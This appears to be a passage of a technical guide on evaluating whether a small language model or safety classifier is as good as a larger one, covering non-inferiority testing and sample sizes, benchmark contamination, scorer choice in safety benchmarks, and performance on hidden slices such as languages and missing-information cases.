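Even very large tests leave some gaps between models unresolved. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examines the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking, the test was too small to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. The number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the tendency of questions on the same subject to go right or wrong together. Kotawala stresses that an unresolved gap doesn't show that the models are equal.

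Some apparent ties are real losses. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compressed part of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and its accuracy over several benchmarks fell by 0.79 points. When they treated the two scores as if they came from separate tests, they couldn't distinguish the fall from noise. Comparing the original and compressed models case by case gave a p-value of about 0.00002, so the loss was almost certainly real.

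### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test asks whether the new model is worse by less than a chosen amount, called the margin. The operator has to show that the loss is small, so a small or noisy test counts against the new model. The steps are:

1. Choose the margin, m, before seeing any results. It should be the largest loss the operator would accept.
2. Run both models on the same n cases and count b and c.
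3. Calculate the loss in accuracy, (b − c) / n, and add 1.645 × √(b + c) / n to get an approximate upper limit on the true loss.
4. Accept the new model only if the upper limit is below m.

The two models were each right on 900 of 1,000 messages, but the new model got 50 wrong that the old one got right, and 50 right that the old one got wrong. Their scores are equal, so the measured loss is zero, but the upper limit on the loss is 1.645 × √100 / 1,000, or about 1.6 points. The new model therefore passes with a margin of 2 points and fails with a margin of 1.

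An equivalence test also checks that the new model isn't better by more than the margin. An operator who wants to switch to a cheaper model usually needs only the one-sided test.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of cases needed. If d is the share of cases that are discordant, then:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of accepting a model that is worse by the full margin. The 0.842 gives a model exactly as good as the old one an 80% chance of passing. If 10% of cases are discordant and the margin is 1 point, n is 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.0001, or about 6,200.

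| Discordant cases | Margin of 0.5 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,900 | 1,200 | 310 |
| 5% | 12,400 | 3,100 | 770 |
| 10% | 24,700 | 6,200 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 49,500 | 12,400 | 3,100 |

Singh uses the same formula for equivalence tests, where it underestimates the number of cases needed. Because these tests set a limit on both sides, an equally accurate model would pass only about 60% of the time with 6,200 cases. Raising that to 80% would take about 8,600 cases.

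Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. The number also depends on the true difference between the models. With a margin of 1 point, an operator needs about 24,700 cases for an 80% chance of a pass if the new model is really half a point worse, and about 2,700 if it is half a point better.

The number of questions needed for a given margin depends on how often the two models disagree, not directly on how hard the benchmark is. Singh finds that MMLU needs almost three times as many questions as the harder GPQA for the same margin, because compressed models disagree with their originals on about 14.0% of MMLU questions and 4.8% of GPQA questions. A small model and a frontier model will probably disagree more than a model and its compressed copy do. If exactly one model is right on 18% of cases, as expected for two 90%-accurate models with independent errors, a 1-point margin would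 take about 11,100 cases.

On a saturated test, the formula gives a deceptively small sample size. Two models that are each 99% accurate can be discordant on at most 2% of cases, so about 1,200 cases are enough for a margin of 1 point. But a 1-point loss in accuracy would double the error rate, from 1% to 2%. Ruling out an increase of more than 10% in the number of errors would require a margin of 0.1 points, and that could require up to 124,000 cases.

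### Separate tests for separate groups

A pass on the whole test doesn't show that the new model is good enough on each slice, meaning a group of cases that share a feature such as a language or a type of harm. Testing one slice to the same standard takes about 6,200 cases from that slice, or 62,000 for ten slices, if the margin and the share of discordant cases are the same. Even then, a model exactly as good as the old one on every slice has an 80% chance of passing each slice's test and only about an 11% chance of passing all ten, if the results are independent. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% would take about 13,400 cases per slice.

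Recall has the same problem, because it depends only on the dangerous cases. If 10% of the dangerous messages are discordant, it takes about 6,200 dangerous messages to show that recall has fallen by less than a point. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.05%, a random sample would need more than 12 million messages to contain that many. In practice, an operator would have to search for dangerous messages, and the ones it found might not be typical.

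### Choosing the margin

Someone who chooses the margin after seeing the results can usually find one that the new model passes. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether a 3-billion-parameter programming model is non-inferior to a 7-billion-parameter one on 542 tasks, with a margin of 3 points. The paper states that this margin was chosen after seeing the data, so a pass would be weaker evidence than if the margin had been set in advance.

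According to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, medical researchers should justify the margin in advance as the largest clinically acceptable difference. The margin should at least be smaller than the standard drug's proven benefit over a placebo. Otherwise, a drug that did nothing could pass. For a classifier, the equivalent of a placebo would be a simple keyword filter. If the old model's recall is only 5 points higher than the filter's, a 5-point margin would let the operator replace the model with the filter.

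Claims about AI models rarely come with a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin set in advance, or with the answers to individual questions that an outsider would need to check the claim. But Singh estimates that 10 of the 11 claims with enough information to judge were based on tests with enough questions for a margin of 2 points.

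Many other comparisons can't support a conclusion either way. In 309 comparisons between recent Llama models and their compressed versions, Singh could show equivalence within 2 points in 17% and a significant difference in 6%. In 78%, the test could show neither. (Three comparisons showed both, because the difference was real but smaller than 2 points.)

### When the task really is solved

A saturated benchmark can still be a good one. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a test is valid and the best models all score near its ceiling, they may simply have mastered the task. A small model that ties with them would then be as good as a frontier model for that task, and the operator would gain nothing by paying for the larger one. All of Land and Bikel's generative models agreed on 8% of the questions, which suggests that some safety decisions are already this easy.

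An operator can check whether this is the explanation by having a few people read the failures. If a model gets 40 of 1,000 cases wrong, they can read all 40 and decide how many are label errors. They should also read a random sample of the apparent successes. The operator should also test harder cases from its own traffic. OpenAI's four models appeared to handle requests about violent wrongdoing reliably until the company tested them on longer, more realistic conversations.

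A saturated test can still rule out a bad model. If several frontier models score 99% on clear cases of self-harm and a small model scores 90%, the operator has good reason to reject the small model before paying for a harder test.

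## Could the score reflect the test more than the model?

Even when scores are well below the maximum, a test can mislead if a model has already seen the answers. Contamination is the presence of test cases, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can answer partly from memory, so its score is a poor guide to how it will handle new messages. The scoring method can also distort a comparison, especially when another model judges free-form answers.

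### How test cases get into the training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, where most public benchmarks are easy to find, so training data often contains exact copies of test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that searches text collections for exact matches. In one large collection of web text, it found matches for 27.7% of MMLU questions and 32.6% of questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test.

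Copies of a prompt can also end up in both the training and test portions of a single dataset. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) checked Aegis 2.0, a set of prompts that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Developers use it to train and test guard models. Of the 1,964 test rows, 219 (11%) had prompts that also appeared in the training portion. For 34 of those, the training and test labels differed.

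Test questions also reach the training data in reworded form. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists translations, blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions as ways this happens.

Sometimes a developer uses the same language model to write both the training cases and the test cases. The two sets will then probably share phrasing, recurring scenarios and labelling patterns, even if the developer removes every test case that also appears in the training data. The tests for Laya and AdaGuard both have this weakness.

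Repeated tuning against a public test can raise a score without any leak. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a classifier, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests each on the same 1,000 cases. Each score has a standard error of about 0.95 points. If the versions made errors independently, the best of the 20 would score about 91.8% on average, by luck. Real versions of one model share many errors, so the boost would be smaller. Alderete and colleagues at first used test data to choose a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They calculated that this choice could add 1.03 points, about as much as the 1.04 to 1.34 points they had gained, so they moved the search to separate data.

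Some developers also tune a model towards a particular benchmark, for example by writing similar training examples or matching its answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and looks for it by comparing models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on altered versions of the same tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may be harder, so tuning may not explain the whole drop.

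### How researchers look for it

An overlap search checks the training data for long runs of words that match the test. A match is clear evidence, but the search misses paraphrases, and outsiders can't run it on most frontier models because the training data is secret.

To catch paraphrases, researchers can convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for the closest training example to each test case. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for AI agents, uses this method. For at least 99.7% of its test instructions, the closest training instruction had a similarity below 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. The overlap was greater when the comparison included descriptions of the agents' tools. The paper notes that similarity can't show whether the overlap affected performance, so it also reports results for a version of the model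 trained on filtered data, which did not do systematically worse. Retraining like this is more informative than a similarity score, but usually only the developer can do it.

Likelihood tests work without the training data because a language model tends to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. One common test, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens, because an unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprising words. But a model may also give a text high probabilities because it is short or formulaic. The tests also need these probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reports that later reinforcement learning can also hide the signs of contamination.

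*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a more direct test on four base models, which are language models not yet trained as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, then kept writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same test, in order and with the answers. Over many runs, it reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions. One of them included the original typo "examble". It is hard to see how a model could do this without having trained on the test. But a model can learn from a test question without reciting it, so a failure to recite the questions is only weak evidence that the model didn't train on them.

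A parallel test is a new set of cases that measures the same skill. If a model does much worse on the new cases than on the old ones, its old score probably came partly from memorization or tuning. The comparison works on any model, including a commercial one, but only if the new cases are as hard as the old ones. Xiao and Cheng found that rewording HellaSwag lowered clean models' scores by about 21 points, as much as it lowered the scores of models deliberately trained on the test, because the rewording had made the questions harder for both groups. A parallel test can also miss contamination if its writer uses the same language model that generated the training data.

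### How much does contamination raise scores?

Some of the best evidence comes from an early set of parallel tests. In 2024, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev released the answers that 47 public models gave to three versions of four benchmarks: the original questions, paraphrases and newly generated questions. They also released results for 74 copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, most of which they had deliberately contaminated.

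Xiao and Cheng reanalysed these answers by measuring how much better each model did on the original wording than on the paraphrases, then subtracting the same gap for a clean model. For copies of Llama 2 that had trained on the test questions, the remaining gap averaged 18.7 points. For two that had trained only on the benchmark's ordinary training set, it was −1.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. As one would expect, the comparison didn't detect the models that had trained on the paraphrases, but the newly generated questions did.

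Among the 47 public models, Xiao and Cheng found little sign that contamination had changed the ranking. The rankings on the original questions and on the paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Of 188 model-benchmark pairs, only three showed extra contamination when compared with both the paraphrases and the new questions. Their method can't detect contamination that affects every model equally. The models are also old now, and newer ones may have seen more of the tests.

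The results in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* look much worse. The last column below counts as wrong every question that a model recited, even those it answered correctly.

| Base model | Average over 20 benchmarks | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

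ERNIE drops from first place to last. But the adjusted score doesn't estimate how ERNIE would have done without the leak, because it might have solved many of the recited questions anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the questions, and its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. The published figures imply that it got about 92% of the recited questions right and about 86% of the rest. If the rest were equally hard and ERNIE hadn't trained on them, the leak would have added only about five points. But ERNIE could have trained on them too without reciting them.

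Exact copies seem to have made almost no difference to one guard model's score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports 199 exact matches between the model's training data and the Aegis 2.0 test. Removing them changed the model's F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230. The conflicting labels in Aegis may help explain this. By Alderete and colleagues' count, a model that remembered every training label would get only 185 of the 219 shared prompts right, or 84%, which is about what a good classifier scores on the other prompts. Some near-copies probably also stayed in the test, because the audit found overlap for 21.3% of the test prompts.

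Scores fall further when the new prompts differ from the old ones in more than wording. Young (2025) tested ten guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The top-scoring model's accuracy fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on new ones, though 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with 62% of the published ones.

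### When does contamination create false parity?

Contamination makes a small model look equal to a frontier model only if it raises the small model's score more. Suppose a model has memorised a share L of the test and gets all of those cases right. If its accuracy on new cases is a, then:

Score = L + (1 − L) × a

Take a small model that is right on 80% of new cases and a frontier model that is right on 90%.

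| Memorised by the small model | Memorised by the frontier model | Small model's score | Frontier model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80% | 90% |
| Half the test | None | 90% | 90% |
| Half the test | Half the test | 90% | 95% |
| None | Half the test | 80% | 95% |

The second row shows a false tie. In the third row, both models memorise the same amount, but the gap still shrinks from ten points to five because the weaker model had more errors that memorisation could correct. So the stable rankings that Xiao and Cheng found don't rule out false parity. Contamination can preserve the order of two models and still bring their scores close enough for someone to call them equal.

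The last row may be common too. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that larger models have more capacity to memorise text word for word. The three models Xiao and Cheng flagged were all large for their time, with 34, 72 and 110 billion parameters. So when a test leaks onto the web and both models train on it, the frontier model may gain more.

Fine-tuning is more likely to favour the small model, because it is usually the only one of the two that is fine-tuned. The small model may then learn patterns in the dataset that help on the test and nowhere else.

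*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how this can produce a tie. Fomin used 18 datasets to train probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect malicious prompts. First he trained and tested the probes on different prompts from the same datasets. Then he held out each dataset in turn, trained a probe on the others, and tested it on the one held out. The scores are areas under the ROC curve.

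| Language model | Same datasets | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A probe on a 2-billion-parameter model does as well as one on a model more than ten times its size on familiar datasets, but much worse on unseen ones. A likely reason is that most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could often get the right answer by recognising where a prompt came from. Another simple classifier identified the source from the same activations 89% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim to have proved this, because removing the shortcuts he identified barely changed the results. The unseen datasets also contain different kinds of attack, which would lower the scores even if the probes had learned no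 shortcuts. None of the four models is a frontier model. The two smallest come from the same family, so size may not be the only cause of their larger drop.

In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) compared small fine-tuned models with GPT-5.6 Luna, which they count as a frontier model. The models had to sort Reddit posts by mental health condition, and each post's label was the forum where it had appeared. The word "anxiety" or a close variant appeared in 69.3% of the posts from the anxiety forum, so Huynh and Pham reran the test after deleting the condition names from every post.

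| Model | F1 for anxiety, original posts | F1 for anxiety, names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| MentalBERT, 110 million, fine-tuned | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no training on the task | 0.806 | 0.720 |

The 3-billion-parameter model and Luna tie on the original posts, but Luna leads by 16 points when the condition names are removed. This matters for screening because the people who most need it may not have named their condition. The gap can arise without any test posts leaking into the training data, and Huynh and Pham had removed the few posts that appeared in both.

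Fine-tuning doesn't always produce such a fragile tie, since MentalBERT stayed within two points of Luna. The deletions may also exaggerate the fine-tuned models' weakness, because they leave odd gaps in the text and those models had trained on intact posts. Huynh and Pham suggest fine-tuning the same model on posts with and without the names, which would show whether training on the names causes the dependence.

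Fine-tuning can also hide the value of a larger model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compared models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. After fine-tuning, the larger models were only slightly better than the smaller ones on the benchmark they had trained for, but on 18 new experiments their advantage was about seven times as large.

Removing leaked copies doesn't solve this problem. Alderete and colleagues deleted the duplicates from Aegis 2.0 before testing, and their best 0.4-billion-parameter classifier still beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter model by 7.8 points. On a set of deliberately disguised prompts from another source, all of their small classifiers lost to the larger model, by 8 to 23 points. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that fine-tuning gives small models an advantage on tests that resemble their training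 data, but much weaker evidence that they match frontier models by memorising test cases.

### How much depends on the scorer?

A safety test for a chatbot usually has a set of harmful requests and a scorer that labels each answer safe or unsafe. The scorer is often another language model with written instructions. Two tests with similar requests can give the same chatbot different scores if one scorer counts any answer as unsafe and the other counts only answers that contain specific harmful detail.

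Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effects of a benchmark's requests and its scorer on safety results. They had 13 open models answer the requests from five benchmarks, then ran every benchmark's scorer on those same answers. For each model, they measured how much the share of answers scored as unsafe varied. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 when the requests changed.

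They call this comparison suggestive, because the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models. But individual scorers differed widely. On the requests from ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's own scorer marked about 97% of answers unsafe, while the scorer from JailbreakBench, which looks for specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same answers.

Changing the scorer or the requests moved the middle-ranked models most, while the safest model and two of the least safe kept almost the same rank. The seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions. Claims of parity are often about models like these, which are close to their neighbours and neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe.

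Agreement between the benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. They ranked the models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but not on privacy, where the correlation was 0.29. Many of the disputed answers discussed a harmful subject without giving practical help, and the scorers used different thresholds for counting such answers as harmful.

### Incoherent answers from small models

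Small models are also hard to score because they sometimes fail to give a meaningful answer. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters on five common safety and bias benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, they gave a harmful answer 0 points, an ambiguous answer 0.5 and a safe refusal 1.

On this scale, a model that answers every harmful request with gibberish averages 0.5, the same as a fluent model that refuses half of the requests and fully helps with the rest. The first model's answers are harmless, but only because it can't follow the requests. Although the first model never refuses anything, it also looks safer than a fluent model that refuses 40% of the requests and helps with the rest.

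On HarmBench, GPT-4o judged 55% of the answers from a subset of 16 models to be ambiguous. On Simple Safety Tests, which uses short and obviously harmful requests, it judged only 6% to be ambiguous. Answers were more often judged ambiguous when they were less coherent, less relevant to the request, or from models without instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The average score therefore partly measures how well a model writes.

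Shaik and colleagues then scored ambiguous answers at several values between 0 and 1, and also tried leaving them out. Each of the 16 models moved across 7.4 ranks on average on HarmBench, but only 0.75 on Simple Safety Tests, even though the answers and the judge's decisions hadn't changed. Nobody checked the ambiguous answers by hand, so we don't know which ranking is closest to the truth. An operator can at least report the share of ambiguous answers next to the average, and treat a ranking as unreliable if it changes with how those answers are scored.

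### What carries over to classifiers?

Both studies score written answers. A classifier that chooses from fixed labels doesn't need a judge, so the half-point problem doesn't arise. But the people who labelled the test still had to decide where discussing a harm becomes helping with it. If they disagree about privacy as much as the scorers did, a classifier's score on privacy cases will depend heavily on whose labels the test uses.

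When a language model has to write its label as text, it can score badly because it fails to give a usable answer. One benchmark that Shaik and colleagues used, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 often began its answer with a word like "Okay" instead of A, B or C, and its accuracy was close to zero, which is almost no evidence of whether the model is biased.

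The same problem can make a large model look worse than it is. In Huynh and Pham's test, GPT-5.6 Luna gave no valid label for about 15% of posts, with or without the names of the conditions, and Huynh and Pham counted these as errors. A stricter answer format might have raised its F1 in both versions, so its tie with the 3-billion-parameter model on the original posts may be partly due to formatting. Claude Sonnet 5, with the same prompt, always gave a valid label and scored 0.846 on the original posts. MentalBERT can't fail in this way, because its final layer always picks one of the labels.

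How a tester scores invalid answers can easily affect measured accuracy more than the difference between two models does. Suppose a model fails to give a valid label on 15% of messages and is right on 95% of the others. Its accuracy is 95% if the tester leaves out the invalid answers, and about 81% if they count as errors. In a live service, flagging all the messages without a valid label would cause more false alarms, letting them all through would cause more misses, and asking the model again takes time and may not help. It is usually better to restrict the model to the allowed labels before the comparison starts, and to report how often it still fails.

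## Which groups of cases does the average hide?

A model can be right about most messages and still fail on one kind, such as messages in Swahili or messages that leave out an important fact. If we divide a test into slices that don't overlap, overall accuracy is the average of the slice accuracies, weighted by size:

Overall accuracy = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + wₖ × aₖ

Each w is a slice's share of the test cases, and each a is the model's accuracy on that slice.

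Suppose a test has 1,000 messages, 20 of which describe self-harm in slang. An old model is 90% accurate on both the slang messages and the other 980. A new model is just as accurate on the other 980 but only 40% accurate on the slang messages. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 40%, or 89%, so a 50-point drop on the slang messages lowers overall accuracy by only one point. If the new model also gets ten more of the other messages right, overall accuracy doesn't change at all.

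High overall accuracy limits how poorly a model can do on a large slice. If overall accuracy is A and a slice contains a fraction w of the cases, accuracy on that slice is at least 1 − (1 − A) / w, the value it takes if every error falls there. With 97% overall accuracy, the model must be at least 94% accurate on a slice containing half of the cases and at least 70% accurate on one containing a tenth. But it could get every case wrong in a slice containing 3% of them.

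The average also weights each group by its share of the test, which may differ from its share of an operator's own traffic. If a fifth of the messages on a platform used this slang, the new model would be 80% accurate there instead of 89%.

### Hidden stratification

Much of the concern about slices comes from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" to mean that a dataset contains groups of cases nobody has labelled, and that a model may do much worse on some of them. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan.

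Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' main example is a model that detects pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The team then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

| | With a drain | Without a drain | All cases |
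|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pneumothorax cases | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Precision | 90% | 60% | |

The model had apparently learned to rely partly on the drain. But a patient with a drain is already diagnosed and in treatment, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The model therefore performed worst on the untreated cases, where a hospital would need it most.

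A model for detecting hip fractures had a similar but smaller weakness. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Some weak slices matter less. A third model, for detecting any abnormality in bone and joint X-rays, did badly on degenerative joint disease, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that this condition is rarely urgent. The labels for the condition were also poor, which may have made the model look worse than it was.

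### How researchers find slices

The simplest way to find these groups is to list categories in advance, such as languages, age groups or types of harm, and label each test case. This only finds weaknesses in categories that someone thought to list. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging don't always match the information that developers have about each case.

Reading the errors, as the radiologist did, can reveal a category that nobody had listed. But it takes a lot of expert time, and a reader can easily miss a pattern that appears in only a few cases.

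Clustering is more automatic. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax cases by the model's internal representation of each image, then compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a person comparing the groups would probably have spotted the problem. The same method barely separated the joint disease cases (12% of one group and 8% of the other). *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason clustering can fail. Training makes a network ignore irrelevant differences, such as how a machine took the image. If one of those differences causes errors, it may not show up in the network's representations.

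Another option is to group cases by which models get them right. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) did this with 2,664 tasks and 18 models. Choosing 50 tasks using these groups gave a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks, so the groups contain information about how models differ.

Language models can also describe the slices in words. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, use one to build a tree of question types:

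1. The language model reads a set of test questions and their correct answers, and proposes several ways to divide them, for example by topic or by the kind of reasoning they need. It doesn't see how the tested models answered.
2. It sorts the questions into the proposed groups.
3. The method scores each division by how consistently each model performs within a group and how much the models differ from each other there. It penalises divisions that leave one group very small.
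4. It keeps the best division and repeats the process inside each group.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well pairs of language models predict each word in about 80 million words of text. It groups words that appear in similar contexts and uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name the groups. Llama 2 and OLMo 2, each with 13 billion parameters, had almost the same average score, but the method found particular kinds of formatting and sentence structure that one model predicted better than the other. These are differences in predicting text, so they may not carry over to classification.

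Some slices are harder to find than others. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which a person is repeatedly asked whether a comment belongs to a slice. The comments chosen are those whose membership is least certain. With a simple classifier, a few hundred answers were enough to learn slices such as comments about women or Christians. Accuracy on slices based on readers' reactions, such as "sad" or "disagree", hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 answers. A neural network did better, reaching 85.8% accuracy on the "disagree" slice with 250 answers. But the dataset already had labels for all these slices, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would find an unknown weakness.

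### When information is missing

A safety classifier often has to judge an incomplete description. Yang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *BoardSafety*, test this with questions about development boards, the small circuit boards that people use to build electronics. The model reads the manufacturer's limits for a board and a description of what someone plans to do with it, then answers "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient information". These are the accuracies of three of the six models they tested:

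| Kind of case (number of cases) | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a limit (113) | 77.0% | 66.4% | 84.1% |
| Well within the limits (58) | 86.2% | 91.4% | 25.9% |
| Explicitly allowed by the manufacturer (24) | 66.7% | 79.2% | 29.2% |
| Same plan on two different boards (32) | 81.3% | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| Just inside or outside a limit (30) | 63.3% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
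| Essential information missing (41) | 19.5% | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| All cases (298) | 69.1% | 65.8% | 49.3% |

Gemma-3-12B had the highest overall accuracy but recognised only 8 of the 41 cases with missing information. None of the six models answered "insufficient information" in more than 4% of cases, although it was the right answer in 14%. Of the 27 cases that every model got wrong, 26 had missing information.

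Because of the benchmark's mix of cases, Gemma's overall score is higher than the accuracy many users would see. On the cases without missing information, its accuracy is 77%. If half of real users' questions lacked an essential fact, which is plausible when people ask about their own projects, its accuracy would be about 48%.

When Yang and colleagues checked the labels, GPT-5.6 agreed with 209 of 220 without seeing them. This suggests that a frontier model would do much better than Gemma, but the comparison is imperfect because they didn't test a frontier model in the same way, and GPT-5.6 Sol had also extracted the rules behind the labels.

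The benchmark also contains minimal pairs, two cases that differ in one fact that changes the right answer. In one pair, someone connects a 9-volt supply to either an Arduino Due, which accepts 6 to 16 volts, or an Arduino MKR WiFi 1010, which accepts at most 5.5 volts. Gemma classified both connections as safe, although its input included the limits for both boards.

Minimal pairs can reveal a weakness that accuracy on the slice hides. In the pairs close to a limit, one case is at 95% of the limit and the other at 105%. Gemma got 19 of these 30 cases right, but it got both cases right in only 4 of the 15 pairs and exactly one right in each of the other 11. A model that always gave the same answer to both cases, regardless of the numbers, would also get exactly one right in each pair, for an accuracy of 50%. So Gemma's 63% on this slice is weak evidence that it was comparing the numbers with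 the limit.

### Languages and types of harm

An average over languages can hide a large gap in one of them. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters, on a general knowledge test that professional translators had put into 14 languages.

| | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 81.6% | 79.4% | 2.2 |
| Spanish | 85.3% | 81.9% | 3.4 |
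| Yoruba | 60.2% | 52.6% | 7.6 |
| Swahili | 72.7% | 63.5% | 9.2 |
| Average of 14 languages | 80.9% | 76.8% | 4.1 |

Each language has the same weight in the average, so a model could lose 14 points in one language while the average fell by only one. The safeguard training doesn't seem to have caused the large gap in Swahili, since the two models were 11.6 points apart before it and the training narrowed the gap. More likely, the smaller model learned less from the limited Swahili text available. An operator with Swahili-speaking users should therefore be especially careful about replacing a large model with a smaller one.

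The same report compares each safeguard model with the model it came from, and says that they generally perform "on par" at avoiding unsafe answers. These are some results for the 20-billion-parameter pair on OpenAI's harder test, the one with long, realistic conversations:

| Share of answers that were not unsafe | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 89.3% | 83.5% |
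| Self-harm, instructions | 89.9% | 86.0% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Other illicit sexual content | 85.2% | 91.8% |
| Plain average of all 11 categories | 84.8% | 82.7% |

The average falls by about two points. But the share of unsafe answers about self-harm intent rises by half, from 10.7% to 16.5%, while the share for sexual content involving minors falls by three-quarters, from 13.4% to 3.3%. OpenAI mentions both the improvements and what it calls minor degradations, but it doesn't say how many conversations each category contains, so some of the differences could be noise.

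These figures all come from using the models for chat, so they don't show how well either model would detect messages about self-harm or classify messages in Swahili.

### New kinds of task

A test can also omit whole types of input. Most guard models were trained to judge single prompts and answers, but operators now want them to check AI agents' actions against a company's own rules.

Feng and colleagues ran several older guard models on two tests of this kind. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 26.2% of the violations on AdaptiveSafety, their own test, and 2.25% (6 of 267) on DynaBench. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model had a slightly higher average than SentGuard on four standard safety benchmarks, so an operator choosing a guard by that average could easily have picked it.

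The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen3Guard. It received each policy in its input, but its definition of unsafe was fixed. Sending a document to the wrong department may break a company's rules without being harmful in any general sense, so a guard for harmful content could reasonably let it through. The operator's guard would still miss nearly all the violations.

A fixed definition can't be the only problem, because YuFeng-XGuard accepts new categories of violation. The 8-billion-parameter version that Feng and colleagues tested caught 29.0% of the violations on AdaptiveSafety. On DynaBench it caught 22.1% and wrongly flagged about 23% of the compliant cases, so its answers there were no better than chance. (It also gave some invalid answers, which counted as errors.)

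Model size isn't the main obstacle either. AdaGuard-8B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, and it caught 82.2% of the violations on AdaptiveSafety and 74.9% on DynaBench. Size mattered more on DynaBench, the less familiar test. The 0.6-billion-parameter AdaGuard was 7 points less accurate than the 8-billion one on AdaptiveSafety but 25 points less accurate on DynaBench, where it wrongly flagged almost three-quarters of the compliant cases.

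*UniGuard* shows that standard tests can reveal little about this kind of ability. It trains Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B further on 1,000 safety cases, most of which it also rewrites as conversations and records of agents at work. The numbers below are F1 scores.

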